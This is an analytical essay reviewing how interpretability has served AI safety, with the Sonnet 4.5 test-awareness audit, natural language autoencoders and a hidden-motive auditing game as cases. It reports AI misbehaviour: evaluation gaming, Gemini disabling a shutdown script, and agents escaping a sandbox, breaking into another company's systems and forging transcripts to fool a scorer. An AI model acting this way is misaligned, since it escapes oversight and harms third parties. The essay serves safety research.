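Some findings may not be real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis picked out regions of the fish's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it didn't correct for the huge number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders, probes and several other tools can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. Findings from these tools may still be true, but a plausible explanation is weak evidence until someone has checked that the same tool finds nothing similar in a random network.

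### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) still listed monitoring and auditing among the uses the field had yet to work out. Nanda and Jack Lindsey were among the many researchers who co-wrote it. Later that year, Lindsey's team at Anthropic produced the best example so far of such a use.

Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and measured misaligned behaviour at 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that researchers looked inside the model and found that its representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. These representations were active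 when the model read emails designed to trick it into blackmail.

Lindsey's team then found a pattern of internal activity associated with the model's awareness of being tested, and subtracted it while the model ran. This technique, called steering, only partly suppressed the awareness, but the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders could also find the pattern, but they worked no better than the team's simpler method.

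The model's true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than 8%, because some awareness of being tested remained, or lower, because changing a model's internal activity may disturb more than the researchers intended. Transformer reports that misaligned behaviour increased only in some cases. Outside observers disagreed about how much the awareness mattered. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which had tested the model separately, could not rule out that awareness partly explained its low rates of deception. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thought awareness had some effect but was not the main cause of the improvement. The model had also improved on the tests that gave it no way to tell it was being tested.

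Even so, the audit showed that a perfect score couldn't be taken at face value. Simply reading the model's output could have revealed part of this, since the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but that wouldn't have shown how the model behaves when its suspicion is weaker. The obvious alternative is to write more realistic tests, which Google DeepMind expects to help for a while and then fail as models learn to recognize them as tests.

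The problem persists. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, though this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

### Turning internal activity into text

Steering works only if researchers already have a suspicion to test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer tool that lets them look without one. One copy of a model receives a long list of numbers recording another copy's internal activity at one moment, and describes that activity in ordinary language. A third copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. The researchers train the describing and reconstructing copies together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so a description scores well if it preserves the information in the original.

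Anthropic used the tool to look for signs that a model knew it was being tested but had not said so. In the blackmail test, the descriptions included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" even when the model had written nothing of the kind. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions showed signs of awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and under 1% in conversations with real users. The last figure is a useful control, because if the tool tended to write about tests regardless of what the model was doing, it would have done so there too. The control is imperfect, since real conversations differ from programming problems in many other ways.

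The tool has also helped researchers fix an ordinary fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the tool's descriptions helped them find the training data responsible. This is almost exactly the benefit claimed in Nanda's first entry.

A stricter trial suggests that the tool is still far from supporting a real audit. Anthropic trained a small model to have one hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. With the new tool, but without access to the training data that had planted the motive, auditors identified the motive between 12% and 15% of the time. Without the tool, they identified it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

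That is at least a fourfold improvement, but the auditors still failed in about six cases out of seven. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden motive, and an audit detects 15% of hidden motives and raises a false alarm for 1% of models without one. The 10% and 1% figures are invented. A positive result then raises the probability of a hidden motive from 10% to about 63%, while a clean result lowers it only to about 9%. To lower it to 1%, the audit would have to catch about 91% of hidden motives. An audit can therefore be good at confirming that a model has a hidden motive but nearly useless for showing that it has none, which is what the route in third place on the 2022 ranking requires.

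The descriptions can also be wrong. Anthropic found that they sometimes mention details that are not in the text the model was reading, such as a white jacket. People can catch those errors by checking the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm what they find by other methods. The tool is also limited by the computation it needs, because it writes hundreds of tokens (fragments of words) for every snapshot it reads.

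### When written reasoning was enough

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is a simpler alternative to using tools that examine their internal activity. In one Google DeepMind investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It had access to the shutdown script and sometimes disabled it, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. Tools that examine internal activity took a lot of resources to apply to so large a model, so the team began with the written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team rewrote the prompt to say that shutting down took absolute priority, the model always complied, and the team ended its investigation.

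A more serious case came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) examines the official reports on the incident. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR's 91-page report does not contain the words "interpretability" or "activation", and Henry found that OpenAI's own report does not either. OpenAI concluded that its system for monitoring written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

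Henry points out a weakness in this evidence. The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and researched how to forge or delete them. METR found small forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. Internal activity would have been harder to tamper with, but METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. Nobody tried interpretability in this case, so it neither failed nor helped.

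### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives reasons to expect written reasoning to become a poorer guide to a model's thinking. More capable models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

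Anthropic's interpretability team historically aimed above all to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. During 2026 it shifted much of its effort to work that might help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching bad intentions that a model doesn't express and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Claude and other AI systems have already shown such behaviour, attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. The team also continues to study how models think and how they generalise from their training.

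According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools of this kind. They can catch problems that a reader of the model's output would miss, but they are not yet reliable enough as a primary line of defence. The team also reports early progress in using AI agents to find the internal components behind some alignment problems.

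A company that runs a tool in production has judged it worth the cost, which is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration. But the company is assessing its own tools on its own models, and the number of incidents the monitors have prevented would be stronger evidence than their use. The tools are also changing quickly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for identifying which concepts a model is using midway through its reasoning, only months after the team published the original method.

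### Training, prediction, knowledge and regulation

Only the modest version of using interpretability in training, in which the tools tilt the process towards honest models, has made progress. One example is the Google DeepMind project that blocked unwanted concepts while a model was learning. In another method, researchers add the unwanted pattern themselves during training and remove it afterwards, so that the model learns the desired solution instead. Google DeepMind says that enough training pressure breaks all such methods. It is most hopeful about cases where a model could learn either of two solutions and needs only a nudge towards the better one.

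This gives some support to both sides of the disagreement in Nanda's group. Pressure does break the tools, as Nanda feared, but gentle pressure early on can still change what a model learns. Neither method was in regular use when Google DeepMind described them in December 2025, because adopting them would require companies to change their training systems considerably. Collecting better training data was also an "extremely strong baseline".

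Predicting future systems has gone worst of the eight routes. Nanda hoped for something like scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, but based on what happens inside the model. The encouraging example in 2022 was a mechanism that forms suddenly during training and brings a sudden gain in ability. No dependable forecasts had followed by the time of Segerie's review. The narrower aim in Lindsey's update is to anticipate how a company's own training will affect the alignment of its next model.

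Microscope AI has one impressive example. In 2023, researchers found concepts inside AlphaZero, a chess program, that strong human players could learn and use. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie admired the work but regarded it as detailed analysis of behaviour with some guidance from the inside. AlphaZero also chooses its own moves, whereas Microscope AI was meant to avoid building systems that act. Segerie expected general-purpose models to make this kind of work unnecessary because people could learn the concepts from them directly. That is plausible for knowledge a model can put into words, but not for knowledge it can't express or withholds.

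On regulation, Segerie gave much more credit to work that never looks inside a model, such as companies' written policies on dangerous capabilities, benchmarks, and alarming demonstrations, than to interpretability. Interpretability may even have done some harm. Segerie quotes the researcher Stephen Casper as saying that excitement about sparse autoencoders led to at least one policy memo that mocked advocates of AI safety on the grounds that interpretability was solved. One memo is not much, but it is the only effect on policy documented here.

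It is hard to assess whether interpretability has helped by changing the field's habits. Segerie reported that even rough introductions to interpretability engaged students more than carefully prepared classes on risk, and so put the subject early in the course. That benefits recruitment, but it is not the change of habits that Nanda described.

### Did the routes fail together?

The routes claimed for interpretability have to a large extent been held up by the same bottleneck, a lack of tools that people can trust. Three of the hopes in the table require people to act on a tool's findings with no other way of checking them: releasing a model because an audit found nothing, training against a tool that can't be fooled, and writing laws that depend on such audits. None of the three has been realised.

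Most of the successes involved findings that could be checked another way. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the researchers changed something inside the model and then watched what it did. When a description pointed to faulty training data, researchers could inspect the data. Chess players could try the new concepts in a game. In each case a mistaken reading would have wasted some time and done little other harm, so an unreliable tool was good enough.

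This explanation doesn't fit prediction, because anyone can check a forecast when the next model arrives. Prediction seems to have stalled for lack of understanding rather than lack of trust. The two obstacles are related, since a tool that explains only part of a model can't rule out problems in the rest, but a field could overcome one without overcoming the other.

Sorting the routes is easy once we know how they turned out, and someone else might sort them differently. But the explanation is more credible because Nanda's 2022 post included auditing for deception as a fallback in case interpretability turned out harder than hoped. It did turn out harder, and the easier route has done better than the full audit.

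Individual tools also have a mixed record. Disappointing results from sparse autoencoders weakened many routes at once, because those routes needed a readable version of the model's internal state. Not all of them failed, since plain steering, probes and translation into text took over some of the work. This shows some robustness to the failure of a single tool. How much depends on whether the newer tools have different flaws, and experiments with random networks suggest that several popular ones share at least one.

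### Which successes were on the list?

Nanda's list plainly described some of the uses that worked. In the first entry, Nanda wrote that researchers could analyse a model to see why it gives misaligned answers, which fairly describes what Lindsey's team does after an incident. The entry on AI that interprets other AI is close to the translation tool, although the tool uses a model to explain a copy of itself, while Nanda had imagined a trusted model explaining a stronger one.

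The Sonnet 4.5 audit is harder to match to an entry on Nanda's list, which included its purpose but not its method. Nanda's auditing entries describe people looking inside a model for signs of misalignment. Lindsey's team used the model's internals to repair a test of its behaviour, and the test, rather than the internals, revealed the problem. The audit fits easily under either auditing or speeding up other research, which shows how broad the entries are.

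The first entry is especially broad. Almost any useful tool speeds up alignment research in some way, and the entry would apply equally well to better tests or a science of deep learning. But it could still have failed. Around the turn of 2025, nearly three years after Nanda wrote it, Segerie couldn't name a single practical goal that mechanistic interpretability served better than older methods. If nothing had changed since, it would have been reasonable to call the top-ranked route a failure.

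The 2022 list does not include monitoring a model while it works. Nanda's audits take place during training or before release, whereas Anthropic's monitors run after release. The 2023 exercise came closer with anomaly detection, which would flag a suspicious answer before anyone acted on it. Anomaly detection was one of the two choices that had surprised Nitishinskaya. The present case for monitoring also depends on models that reason at length in writing and may stop doing so openly, a situation that hardly existed in 2022. This modestly supports Ngo's view that the uses of new knowledge are hard to foresee, though this use took four years to appear rather than a century.

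### New routes for old

If supporters had started from the conclusion, new routes should have appeared as the old ones failed, and this partly happened. In December 2025, Google DeepMind set out new theories of change: working out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused, helping other areas of safety, preventing the worst actions of models that might be misaligned, and influencing training. It chose them so that none would need highly certain explanations. The team no longer hopes to prove that a model is aligned, and instead looks for enough evidence about a single incident. A sceptic can call this moving the goalposts, which we would expect from the hiring experiments, where people adjusted the criteria to suit the candidate they preferred.

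The timing of the changes and what the teams gave up suggest that their confidence depended on results. Part of the fallback was already in the 2022 post. The Sonnet 4.5 audit came before Google DeepMind's new theories and a year before Anthropic's announcement, so both teams were moving towards something that had worked as well as away from something that hadn't. Google DeepMind also cut back its research on sparse autoencoders after its own tests went badly, and both companies have largely set aside the goal that had defined their teams.

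Both teams still work on interpretability, partly because they now define it more broadly. Google DeepMind accepts that its new approach is broader than classic mechanistic interpretability, and it encourages researchers to read a model's written reasoning before they try anything more elaborate. That is sensible advice, but if the Gemini investigation counts as a success for interpretability, then a simpler method can never outperform interpretability, because the simpler method is now counted as part of it. The table lists the investigation as a win for the simpler method.

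This evidence covers one famous case, judged by people who know how it turned out, and forgotten lists might have done worse. Most of the evidence comes from companies that build the tools or from a critic's assessment of a critique. Every success concerns current models, although the routes were meant for future ones. Nobody knows what the same researchers would have achieved elsewhere. Segerie believes that the agendas the critique recommended instead, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, have done more for safety.

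The verdict could also change. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field gave up on reading networks directly because of a mistake. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model. With newer models and better tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses examined in one large model have a single main job, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and presents this as a working hypothesis. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also far from knowing what the whole network will do. But if the hypothesis holds up, the routes that stalled because they needed a complete explanation could become viable again, probably together.
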